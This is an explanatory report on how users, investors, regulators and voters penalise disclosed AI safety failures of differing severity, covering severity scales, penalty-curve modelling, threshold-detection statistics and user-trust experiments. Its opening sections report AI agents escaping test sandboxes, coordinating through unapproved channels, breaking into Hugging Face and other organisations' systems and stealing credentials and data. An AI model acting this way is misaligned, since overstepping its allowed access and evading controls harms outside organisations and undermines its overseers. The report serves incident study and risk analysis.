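# How users, investors, regulators and voters respond to disclosed AI safety failures of differing severity

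## What counts as a disclosed AI safety failure, and how severity is judged

An AI safety failure is a case in which an AI system causes harm, comes close to causing it, or shows in a test that it could. Some failures never become known outside the company that built the system. When one does become public, users can leave, investors can sell, regulators can impose sanctions, and voters can turn against the officials responsible for oversight. Evidence on these reactions comes from experiments with users, studies of share prices, regulators' past actions and research on political scandals. A central question is whether the reactions are stronger when the failure is more severe. This matters for safety because developers hold much of the evidence about their own systems, and a company that expects to be punished as harshly for disclosing a minor failure as for a disaster has a reason to test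 less and publish less.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits people had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An evaluation finding is a dangerous ability or behaviour that testers see before it has led to an incident or near miss.

Many evaluation findings come from frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers usually report these findings in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how it behaved in tests. The tests run in a "sandbox", which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that limits what code a model can run and whether its actions can reach the outside world.

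Asianet Newsable reported a typical evaluation finding from Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic said these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete the task any other way. Press coverage often fails to separate test findings from harmful events. The same article, citing the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of "incidents", but some of these were behaviours in tests designed to provoke them. Readers who take that figure as a count of harmful events will greatly overestimate the harm.

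A test can also turn into an incident. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which summarise annotations of a public collection of AI failures, treat developers' tests in controlled conditions as less likely to expose people or property to harm. That assumption is sensible for a self-driving car on a closed track, but it depends on the controls working. In July 2026, two frontier developers announced that the controls on their tests had failed.

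### The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI models could attack computer systems, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. By OpenAI's account, agents got out of their test environment, pooled their work through unapproved channels and, while looking for answers to the test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models and datasets. Over several days from 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset and took control of an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

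One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. *Incident 1604*, the AI Incident Database's entry for the breach, also lists a New York Times report that two employees had raised security worries with top executives months earlier and were ignored.

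The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, they did have access, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise. In the worst case, they took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful software that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to go further. In the third, the model stopped after concluding that its target was real. The earliest incident was in April.

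The two companies' failures also reached the public by different routes. A failure is self-disclosed if the developer reports it before others do, and exposed if someone else makes it public. Anthropic self-disclosed its breaches. It found them on 24 July, told the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July and published on 30 July, and those organisations had noticed nothing. The Hugging Face case combined both routes. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a Reuters count of more than 15 OpenAI-related incidents in two months, some of which were exposed by outside researchers and one by the Australian prime minister, who told the United Nations that OpenAI agents had broken into a government health data portal.

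### The parts of severity

The severity of a failure combines the harm done, the harm risked, the number of people or organisations affected, and how reversible the damage is. The developer's fault describes the company more than the event, but it belongs in the comparison because people deciding whether to punish a company are likely to ask what it knew and what it neglected.

Two failures can easily rank in opposite orders depending on which of these parts is used. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Her death is far worse than the breach of Hugging Face by harm done and by reversibility, since nobody was hurt in the breach. The breach is probably worse by harm risked, because agents that can break into a company's servers unprompted could affect many more people than one car can.

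Anthropic's cases also show, on a smaller scale, that ranking failures by number affected can give a different order from ranking them by seriousness. Anthropic regarded the theft from the live database as the most serious impact it had found, although it affected one company. A ranking by number affected would put the harmful software first, because it ran on 15 systems.

A company can also be clearly at fault for a failure that does little harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its website chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about claiming a refund on a bereavement fare. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic was more at fault depends on which lapse is being compared. OpenAI overlooked more warnings, but Anthropic took longer to notice. About three months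 passed between Anthropic's first breach and its discovery, compared with nine days for the Hugging Face attack, although the unapproved internet access that led up to that attack dated back to May.

### How public scales grade failures

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) has the most widely usable set of definitions, which separate actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event that directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.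 A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to such an event. The most severe category is an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope.

The definition of an incident given earlier is broader than the OECD's because it includes cases where a system broke its limits but hurt nobody. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm, including scope, geographic scale, recurrence and reversibility, but not the developer's fault. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as "serious", and laws that require developers to report incidents set their own thresholds.

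The AI Incident Database takes a different approach to near misses. One of the schemes it hosts, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and grades harm in five steps:

- Negligible: minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy.
- Minor: limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties.
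- Moderate: injuries without deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests.
- Severe: a small number of deaths or grave injuries, or significant disruption on at least a regional or national scale.
- Critical: many deaths, or serious disruption on a national or global scale.

In the CSET scheme, each grade from "minor" upwards covers both harm that occurred and harm that nearly occurred, so a near miss that almost killed many people gets the same grade as an event that did kill them. The OECD would classify the near miss as a hazard and the fatal event as an incident. CSET uses separate fields to record whether an event was a near miss and whether it was accidental or deliberate, so fault doesn't affect its severity grade either.

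Annotators do not always find the scale easy to apply. Of the hundred incidents graded under that scheme, they rated 46 negligible and 16 unclear. Eight incidents involved a death, but only six were graded "severe" and at most one can have the grade above it. At least one fatal case must therefore have a lower grade or no clear grade, which is odd given the scale's wording.

Later schemes try to make grading more exact. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's categories, adds measurable criteria and scores ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). According to the AI Incident Database, its designers do not claim that levels are equivalent across types of harm, so a 3 for financial loss is not necessarily as severe as a 3 for physical injury. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models classify the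 incidents. This allows the tracker to cover many cases but is a reason to check individual scores before relying on them.

The OECD's incident monitor, which also writes its labels by machine, gives the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches the same label, so readers can't tell from the labels which was worse. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the OpenAI breach as an AI incident on the ground that it disrupted critical infrastructure, which overstates the role of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes Anthropic's breaches as an AI incident on the ground of harm to property.

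Under the AI Incident Database's editorial rules, a case qualifies only if it is a specific event, the harm would not have happened without the AI system, and the harm goes beyond "ordinary friction". A wrong answer about a refund is close to that minimum.

### Six failures, part by part

The grades below are unofficial judgements based on published accounts, and the rows run roughly from least to most harm. Besides the cases already described, the table includes a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI attributed the leak to its agents in September 2026.

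| Failure | Harm done | Harm risked | Number affected | Reversibility | Developer's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 tries to leave its sandbox in tests (2026) | None reported | High, if the behaviour appeared outside a test | None reported | Nothing to undo | Low: Anthropic looked for the behaviour and published the rate |
| Air Canada's chatbot gives a wrong answer on a refund (ruling in 2024) | Trivial: a few hundred dollars | Low | One passenger | Full: the airline had to pay | High, and the airline's as operator of the chatbot |
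| OpenAI agents leak ChatGPT users' images (2026) | Low to moderate: loss of privacy | Moderate | The owners of 53 images | Poor: nobody can be sure of recalling every copy | Unclear |
| Claude models enter three organisations (2026) | Moderate: credentials and live data taken | High | Three organisations; 15 systems ran the harmful software | Partial: owners can replace credentials but cannot undo the access to data | Moderate: a faulty set-up and too little monitoring |
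| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face (2026) | Moderate: credentials and limited private data taken | Very high | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and some account holders | Partial, for the same reason | High: staff had seen warning signs |
| Uber's automated test car kills a pedestrian (2018) | Grave: one death | Moderate: further deaths on the road | One person and her family | None | Shared with a safety driver who was not watching the road |

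The rows are sorted by one column, and sorting them by any other would change their order. The evaluation finding comes first in order of harm done but near last in order of harm risked. The refund case has one of the highest grades for fault.

### The Hugging Face breach as the hard case

The breach of Hugging Face was a moderately bad security incident in terms of harm done, the kind companies regularly suffer. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that it "is still the most severe event we've seen", according to an Associated Press report that the Hindustan Times cited. He must have been considering more than lasting damage, because the breach would hardly stand out on that measure alone.

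Severity is probably judged more by the harm a failure risked than by the harm it caused. In the breach, hundreds of agents worked together against an outside company. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards highly capable agents can get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. On this view, the stolen data mattered less than the evidence that agents could act this way.

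The public scales allow either reading. A CSET annotator who graded only what happened would probably choose "moderate", but one who believed the agents had come close to disrupting services across a country could choose "severe" or "critical". It is unclear from the published accounts how close they came. Under the OECD's definitions, the breach is an incident because of what it did, and arguably also a serious hazard because of what it could have led to.

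Altman's ranking covers only what OpenAI has seen, and a company has some interest in keeping attention on an event everybody already knows about while newer ones become public. Even so, the case is hard to measure, because a researcher would record a strong public reaction to the breach as an overreaction when comparing penalties with the harm done, but might find it proportionate when comparing them with the harm risked.

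Four groups can impose those penalties. Users can abandon a product or use it less. Investors can sell their shares or, if a company is not listed, invest only at a lower valuation, which is the threat that applies to OpenAI and, until its planned listing, to Anthropic. Regulators can fine a developer, order changes or restrict a product. Voters cannot penalize a company directly, but they can remove officials they blame for lax oversight, which gives officials a reason to act against the company. Each group can observe different parts of severity. A passenger can discover that a chatbot misled him about a refund, but he learns about the harm risked in a closed test only if somebody discloses it. A regulator that can demand internal records can judge fault far better than users or voters can.

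## The shapes a penalty can take as failures get worse

Each of these groups has its own response curve, which plots the penalty it imposes against the severity of the disclosed failure. Severity, s, runs from 0 to 10, and the penalty, P(s), runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most the group could impose. The curve depends on whether a researcher measures severity by harm done or by harm risked, because the two measures can place a case like the Hugging Face breach at very different points on the scale.

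If a curve is proportional, each extra point of severity adds the same amount to the developer's penalty. With a threshold, the penalty stays low until severity passes some level and then jumps. A saturating curve rises so steeply at the start that even minor failures bring nearly the full penalty. With a flat curve, the penalty is the same for any failure, however bad. The table gives an invented example of each, and in all four the penalty is 0 when there is no failure.

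| Shape | Formula for s above 0 | s = 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | P = 10s | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold | P = 10 up to s = 5, and 100 above it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Saturating | P = 100(1 − e^(−s)) | 63 | 86 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flat | P = 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

From severity 6 upwards, all the curves except the proportional one are flat. A researcher with data only on severe failures could therefore rule out a proportional curve but would struggle to choose among the others.

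The proportional curve is not a safe default. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) starts from the puzzle that risks experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. If that happens often enough, penalties may barely depend on how experts grade a failure.

### The marginal penalty

The marginal penalty is the increase in the penalty when a failure is one level more severe, P(s + 1) − P(s). On the proportional curve it is always 10. On the threshold curve it is 90 between severities 5 and 6 and zero between all other adjacent levels. On the saturating curve it falls from 23 between severities 1 and 2 to less than half a point between 5 and 6. On the flat curve it is zero between any two adjacent levels of failure.

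The idea comes from the economics of crime. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, noted that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. A harsh penalty for small offences deters people from offending at all, but it gives those who offend anyway no reason to hold back. Some evidence suggests that offenders respond to this incentive. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, used data on US prison inmates over 50 years and found that steeper sanctions went with less severe crimes, though this is a correlation.

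A developer doesn't choose how severe an accident will be, but its precautions can limit the severity. For example, monitoring might catch a runaway agent on its first day instead of its ninth. Such precautions let the developer avoid the marginal penalty, which is the added penalty for a more severe accident. If the curve is flat, the penalty is the same at every severity, so precautions reduce it only if they prevent the failure or keep it from becoming public.

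That last exception matters because the response curve covers only disclosed failures. Stigler noted that deterrence depends roughly on the punishment multiplied by the probability of receiving it, and that the state pursues large crimes more tenaciously than small ones. Suppose the penalty is 40 at every severity, but a failure of severity 1 has a 10% chance of becoming public and a failure of severity 10 has a 90% chance. The expected penalties are then 4 and 36, so the developer still has a reason to avoid the worse failure.

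### Why surprise matters

People also react to surprise, the gap between what a disclosure shows and what they expected. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose people know that a developer has had a failure but not how severe it was, and they think the developer is careful with probability 0.70. Failures are severe 10% of the time at careful developers and 50% of the time at careless ones. The probability that the developer is careful and the failure was severe is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, and the probability that it is careless and the failure was severe is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. If people learn that the failure was severe, their belief that the developer is careful therefore falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15) = 0.32. If they learn instead that it was minor, the belief rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15) = 0.81.

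So news that a failure was minor can improve a developer's reputation. This depends on the assumption that people already knew a failure had happened. The 0.70 reflects that knowledge, and people are relieved to learn that the failure was minor.

If nobody knew of any failure, the disclosure also reveals that one happened. Suppose that 20% of careful firms and 60% of careless firms have a failure in a given year, and that people again start with a 0.70 belief that the firm is careful. News of a minor failure now lowers that belief to 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.09) = 0.58, and news of a severe one lowers it to 0.13. A careful firm's failure is 1.8 times as likely to be minor as a careless firm's (90% against 50%), so news of a minor failure lowers the belief only if careless firms fail more than 1.8 times as often as careful ones.

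The same reasoning can produce a nearly saturating curve. If only 2% of careful firms have a failure in a year, with the other numbers unchanged, a minor failure lowers the public's belief that the firm is careful from 0.70 to 0.12, and a severe one lowers it to 0.02. The minor failure does 84% as much damage as the severe one because the public regards any failure as a sign of carelessness.

Real disclosures differ in the same way. When Anthropic announced its breaches, people learned of the failures and their severity at the same time. After the run of OpenAI-related incidents in 2026, one more minor incident could hardly have surprised anyone. Audits of public officials provide better evidence on how much prior beliefs matter, at least for voters.

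*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people will probably write off an event as a one-off unless it is well outside what they thought plausible. Bayes' rule, by contrast, implies that even a small surprise should change beliefs a little. If the essay is right, the penalty would jump at the severity at which a failure stops looking like bad luck. That threshold would move as people got used to AI failures, so one measured in 2024 might no longer hold in 2026.

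### Telling a threshold from a steep slope

A jump and a steep slope look similar in noisy data, and a good straight-line fit does not rule out a jump. *Distribution-based covariate assessment using wasserstein distance in population pharmacokinetic models* includes a simulation in which patients' drug clearance rate changed abruptly at one level of a blood protein. A straight line still fitted the data with a p-value below 0.001.

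Researchers often begin with binned estimates. They sort the failures by severity, divide them into groups of equal size and plot the average penalty in each group. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, explain several ways in which this can mislead:

- Researchers usually pick 10 or 20 bins out of habit, and too few bins can hide a bend. The best number grows with the cube root of the sample, so eight times as many cases justify twice as many bins.
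- The estimate is a staircase by construction. A step between two neighbouring bins is therefore no evidence of a jump.
- A researcher who draws a separate confidence interval around each bin's average, and finds that no straight line passes through them all, cannot conclude that the relationship is curved. That conclusion needs a confidence band, which covers the whole curve at once.

A formal test based on the same idea rejected a straight line in their simulated data with both 1,000 and 482 observations. The software that Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019) describe in *Binscatter Regressions* runs such tests and chooses the number of bins. But a saturating curve would also lead the test to reject a straight line, so a rejection does not establish a threshold.

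AI severity scales such as CSET's make it harder to tell whether the penalty jumps or climbs steeply as failures get worse, because they group failures into categories. If the average penalty is much higher for "severe" failures than for "moderate" ones, either pattern could explain the difference, since the scale has no grades in between.

A spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end, avoids bins and doesn't require guessing the curve's shape. It is useful for a first look, but it will show a sudden jump at a real threshold as a short, steep climb.

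A test for a break is more direct. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a suitable equation, which for penalties is:

P = a + b(s − c) + d·1(s > c) + g(s − c)·1(s > c) + noise

Here c is the suspected threshold, and 1(s > c) equals 1 for failures above it and 0 otherwise. The size of the jump is d, and g is the change in slope. If d is clearly above zero, the penalty jumps at c. If only g differs from zero, the curve has a kink, where it bends without jumping. If the penalty rises steeply at a steady rate, b is large and d and g are near zero.

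This works best when the researcher knows c in advance. A regulator's threshold may be written into law, for example, although the test can mislead if developers get their failures graded just below it. Users and investors have no written threshold, so the researcher has to try many values of c and keep the one that fits best. This search always produces a best-fitting c, even when there is no real break. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017) account for this in *chngpt*, a software package for these models, by simulating how good the best fit would look if there were no break. With 250 observations, their test wrongly detected a break in 5.5% of simulations for a simple step and in 7.3% for a model with both a jump and slopes.

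Locating the break takes more data. In the same simulations, where the predictor had a standard deviation of 1.6, the middle half of the estimates of the break's location spanned 0.31 for a simple step with 250 observations. Telling a threshold from a steep slope requires a model with slopes as well as a jump. For that model, the middle half of the estimates spanned 1.47 with 250 observations and 0.57 with 2,000.

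Hidalgo, Lee and Seo (2017) argue in *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models* that researchers usually have no prior reason to assume that the curve jumps or that it only bends, and that conclusions depend too heavily on which they assume. Either assumption would remove some of this uncertainty, but their method is valid in both cases. If the curve only bends, however, the method's error in locating the bend shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases.

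To test for a jump in penalties at a suspected severity threshold, a study could compare failures up to half a point above the threshold with those up to half a point below. To have an 80% chance of detecting a jump of size d at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 16 × (σ/d)² failures on each side, where σ is the standard deviation of penalties among similar failures. If the jump is half of σ, that makes 64 on each side. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 10, each side holds 5% of all failures, so the study would need about 1,280 in total. It would need more if penalties also changed gradually with severity within that range.

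The largest public collections are about that size or bigger. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. But most AI failures have no measurable effect on a share price or a user count, and the cases are not independent. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many of them. Rating each case more often doesn't help either. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 44,940 severity ratings, but at 30 ratings per incident, they cover only 1,498 incidents.

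Errors in the severity grades can also hide a real threshold. Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2022), in *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds in chronic risk*, simulated 2 million people in 100 cities where air pollution was harmless up to a certain level and increasingly deadly above it. They added random error to each city's pollution reading. In one set of simulations, the model with the true threshold clearly beat a model without one in 99 of 100 runs when the error was small, but in only 37 when it was large. Some of the fitted splines curved the wrong way. The large population did not solve the problem, because everyone in a city shared the same faulty reading.

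Errors in AI severity grades are probably large. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for 2025 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 12 entries, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. When grades are this uncertain, a study that finds no threshold is weak evidence that penalties are proportional to severity.

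### What can produce a false threshold

Random errors in the data tend to hide thresholds, but other faults can make one appear where none exists. Suppose a record contains 1,000 failures, with 100 at each severity from 1 to 10. The true curve is proportional and has no threshold. The developer's penalty averages 10 times the severity, but luck makes it 10 higher for half of the failures at each severity and 10 lower for the other half.

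**Only serious or newsworthy failures become public.** Suppose that 10% of failures up to severity 5 become public, compared with 90% of those above it. If a researcher with access to the developers' internal records counts each hidden failure as a penalty of zero, the average penalty will be 5 at severity 5 and 54 at severity 6. Leaving out the hidden failures brings the averages back to 50 and 60, which shows that the jump came from the change in visibility and that the public's response to the failures it knew about had no threshold.

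Such a gap in visibility is plausible. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass to appear in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the people who run the database have to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If a dramatic failure has an 80% chance of passing each filter, it has a 26% chance of passing all six. A less dramatic failure with a 50% chance at each filter has less than a 2% chance of passing them all. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

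Dropping the hidden failures is not enough if the reaction determines which failures become visible. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press tends to report surprising or controversial cases. If failures up to severity 5 enter the record only when they brought the heavier of the two possible penalties, the recorded average at severity 5 is 60, the same as at severity 6, and the curve has a false flat stretch. This selection could hide a real threshold. Researchers can guard against it by using records that firms must file whatever the reaction, such as vehicle crash reports.

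**Grading severity after seeing the reaction can make a steady rise in penalties look like a threshold.** Suppose the average penalties at severities 4 to 7 are 40, 50, 60 and 70. At severity 5, half of the failures have a penalty of 40 and half have 60. At severity 6, half have 50 and half have 70. Annotators who cannot easily tell severity 5 from severity 6 use the penalty to decide, so they grade failures with penalties of 40 or 50 as 5 and those with penalties of 60 or 70 as 6. The recorded averages become 40, 45, 65 and 70, which doubles the middle step and halves the steps on either side.

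*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that people grade harm in incident databases by hand and inconsistently, according to their own exposure and understanding, so hindsight could affect the grades. Researchers can check for this by having new annotators grade the same failures from descriptions that leave out the press coverage, fines and share prices. If the jump in the penalty shrinks, hindsight caused at least part of it.

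**Media attention rises with severity.** In another version of the imaginary record, severity affects the penalty only through media coverage. A failure with little coverage carries a penalty of 20 and one with heavy coverage carries a penalty of 80, however bad the failure was. If 10% of failures at severity 5 and 90% at severity 6 get heavy coverage, the average penalty rises from 26 to 74. The jump disappears if we compare only failures that had the same amount of coverage.

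This threshold is useful for predicting the developer's penalty, which is far larger at severity 6. But it doesn't describe how people judge failures, and it could move if editors changed what they covered.

The check needs a good measure of attention, and incident databases do not provide one. *From Incidents to Insights* warns that the number of reports attached to an incident does not measure the coverage it received. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that this can split a failure that stays in the news into several entries. Press archives would be better, but coverage can also be a result of the penalty, since a fall in a company's share price is news. A cleaner test would compare failures of similar severity that became public on busy and quiet news days, because the timing of unrelated news is mostly luck.

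## How users' trust and use change after minor and severe failures

Users can respond to a failure by trusting the system less, relying on it less within a task, or leaving, either by cancelling a subscription or by switching to a competitor. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by observing how often people follow the system's advice. A fall in trust costs the developer nothing until people change what they do. Most experiments measure trust or the intention to use the system again, so they are better evidence about attitudes than about lost business.

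### Trust after minor and severe errors

Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022), in *Off the Mark*, a working paper that preceded their journal article *Socially (un)acceptable errors of AI* (2025), compared technical errors with social ones. A technical error is a failure to carry out the task, while a social error is an output that may be technically correct but breaks a social norm. They asked 268 people in the United States to imagine asking a voice assistant for a joke in front of family and friends. Each person read about one of five outcomes:

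- No error: the assistant told a harmless joke.
- Minor technical error: after three attempts, it said that it could not help.
- Severe technical error: it did not respond at all.
- Minor social error: it told an offensive joke about blondes.
- Severe social error: it told a racist joke about people of colour.

Severity strongly affected whether people intended to use the assistant again after a social error, but made almost no difference after a technical one. On a scale from 1 to 7, intention averaged 5.37 after the minor social error and 3.46 after the severe one, compared with 3.44 and 3.41 for the technical errors. A repeat of the experiment with 339 people found the same pattern, with averages of 4.62 and 2.35 for the social errors and 3.35 and 3.52 for the technical ones. Minor and severe social errors differed by about 1.0 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.3 in the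 second, which is very large for an experiment of this type.

The flat result for technical errors is limited evidence about the effect of severity, because the user gets no joke in either version and participants may have seen little difference in the harm. Mueller and colleagues checked that people considered the severe errors worse, but they pooled technical and social errors in that check.

Trust was also lower after a minor social error, though not as low as after ignored requests. In a third study, with 301 people, the assistant played a song with explicit lyrics, ignored several requests for music or played a harmless song. Trust in its competence ended at 4.50 after the explicit song, 3.43 after the ignored requests and 5.16 after the harmless song.

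A fourth study asked participants to rate the severity of an assistant's error themselves, so it covers more than two levels of severity. The assistant made either a technical error, failing to suggest any gifts, or a social one, suggesting offensive gifts such as a T-shirt with a slogan about hitting women. Participants who rated the error's severity below about 4.5 out of 7 saw the assistant as more competent after the social error than after the technical one. Above that level the difference was no longer statistically detectable, but this does not show that the penalty jumps there. The ratings also have the hindsight problem described earlier, because people who already disliked the assistant may have rated its error as more severe.

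In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by having a separate group of 117 people grade the errors beforehand. In the main experiment, 364 participants worked with an AI system that classified 14 images. They acted either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators looking for images harmful to children. Most saw the system make one mistake, which was always a false alarm, while a control group saw none.

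Trust averaged 3.27 out of 5 in the low-severity conditions and 3.03 in the high-severity ones. Freel and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.04, meaning that severity explained 4% of the variation in trust that the other factors did not. The test statistic in the same table implies only about 1%, so the overall effect was small.

The effect was much larger when a severe error came last in the military task, where trust was 0.85 points lower than among people who saw no error. After a minor error in the same position, trust was about 0.10 points higher than in the matching error-free group. In the social media task, trust was 0.55 points lower after a severe final error, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that moderators forgave the error.

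Timing may matter because a late error leaves the system no chance to regain users' trust. One social media participant who saw the error at the start wrote that the system went from a bad tool to a surprisingly good one. News of a real failure often comes after months of satisfactory use, so it is more like the late error than the early one.

An experiment at the University at Buffalo also found that people forgave minor errors. Gonzalez, Amo and Das Smith (2025), in *Building Trust in AI*, gave more than 300 working adults scenarios in which they relied on AI for decisions at work. Some participants read that the AI was highly competent and others read a neutral description. They were then told that it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. According to the university's own account, *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025), people tended to forgive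 minor errors, especially if they had read that the AI was competent. After a major error, trust fell sharply and the favourable description did not help. The account gives no effect sizes, and the paper's abstract mentions only the benefit of describing the AI as competent, so it is unclear how far trust fell.

The table shows how much ratings changed in the two experiments that allow a comparison with an error-free case. Mueller and colleagues' figures are for the assistant's perceived competence on a seven-point scale, and Freel and colleagues' are for trust on a five-point scale.

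| Experiment | Change after a minor error | Change after a severe error | Minor penalty as a share of the severe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues, technical error, first study | −1.75 | −2.06 | 85% |
| Mueller and colleagues, technical error, second study | −1.09 | −1.17 | 93% |
| Mueller and colleagues, social error, first study | −0.31 | −1.64 | 19% |
| Mueller and colleagues, social error, second study | −0.23 | −1.30 | 18% |
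| Freel and colleagues, last image in the military task | +0.10 | −0.85 | None |

The technical errors fit a saturating curve. The social errors and the military false alarms look more like a threshold, though two levels of severity are too few to establish one. A proportional curve would fit the social errors equally well if the joke about blondes were about a fifth as bad as the racist one.

### Reliance after an error

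Evidence on reliance is older and also mixed. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews experiments in which people chose between an algorithm's advice and a person's. People who knew nothing about either adviser's performance had no preference. Seeing the adviser make mistakes reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the person, unless the algorithm could learn.

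In contrast, Freel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure. One plausible reason for the difference is that people can easily ignore an algorithm's forecast when a human forecast is available, whereas someone who stops relying on an automated monitor has to do the monitoring themselves. If so, reliance after a severe failure depends partly on how much work the system saves, and a user might lose much of their trust in a chatbot but keep using it almost as often.

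### Why a small error can cost so much

A common explanation for harsh reactions to small errors is that people expect machines to be perfect, so any error surprises them. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed how this surprise can make a minor failure nearly as damaging as a severe one. Mueller and colleagues' results support a narrower version of this explanation. They argue that people credit machines with thinking ability but not emotional ability, and so are surprised when a machine fails to carry out a simple command but not when it tells a tasteless joke.

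The Buffalo result is harder to explain this way. People who had read that the AI was highly competent should have found a small error more surprising, yet they were more forgiving. They may have treated the error as an exception because they had reason to believe the AI was normally good. Freel and colleagues' participants also had reason to believe this, because they had watched the system classify 13 images correctly. In the joke experiment, participants knew nothing about the assistant's performance except the failure. This difference could explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. It also suggests that regular users of an established product will be more forgiving of a small failure than the joke experiment implies.

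*To Err is (Not) Human* (Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak, 2022) proposes instead that people think machines cannot tell small errors from large ones. Suppose people believe that in 1,000 operations a human surgeon makes 20 errors, 2 of them severe, while a robot makes 8, 4 of them severe. The robot makes fewer errors, but a cautious patient would still choose the human, who makes fewer severe ones. People with this belief would also take a minor error by the robot as a sign that a severe one is just as likely.

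People seem to expect an AI's errors to be severe about as often as they are minor. Escoe and colleagues showed participants two graphs of errors by severity, one with many errors that were mostly minor and the other with fewer errors spread evenly between minor and severe. Most participants said the second graph better described a robot surgeon, and most said the same of a driverless car. In another experiment, with about 300 people, participants preferred a human to an AI for emergency surgery, where severe errors were possible, but had no preference for an X-ray, where only minor errors were possible. Surgery also takes more skill than an X-ray, which may explain part of the difference.

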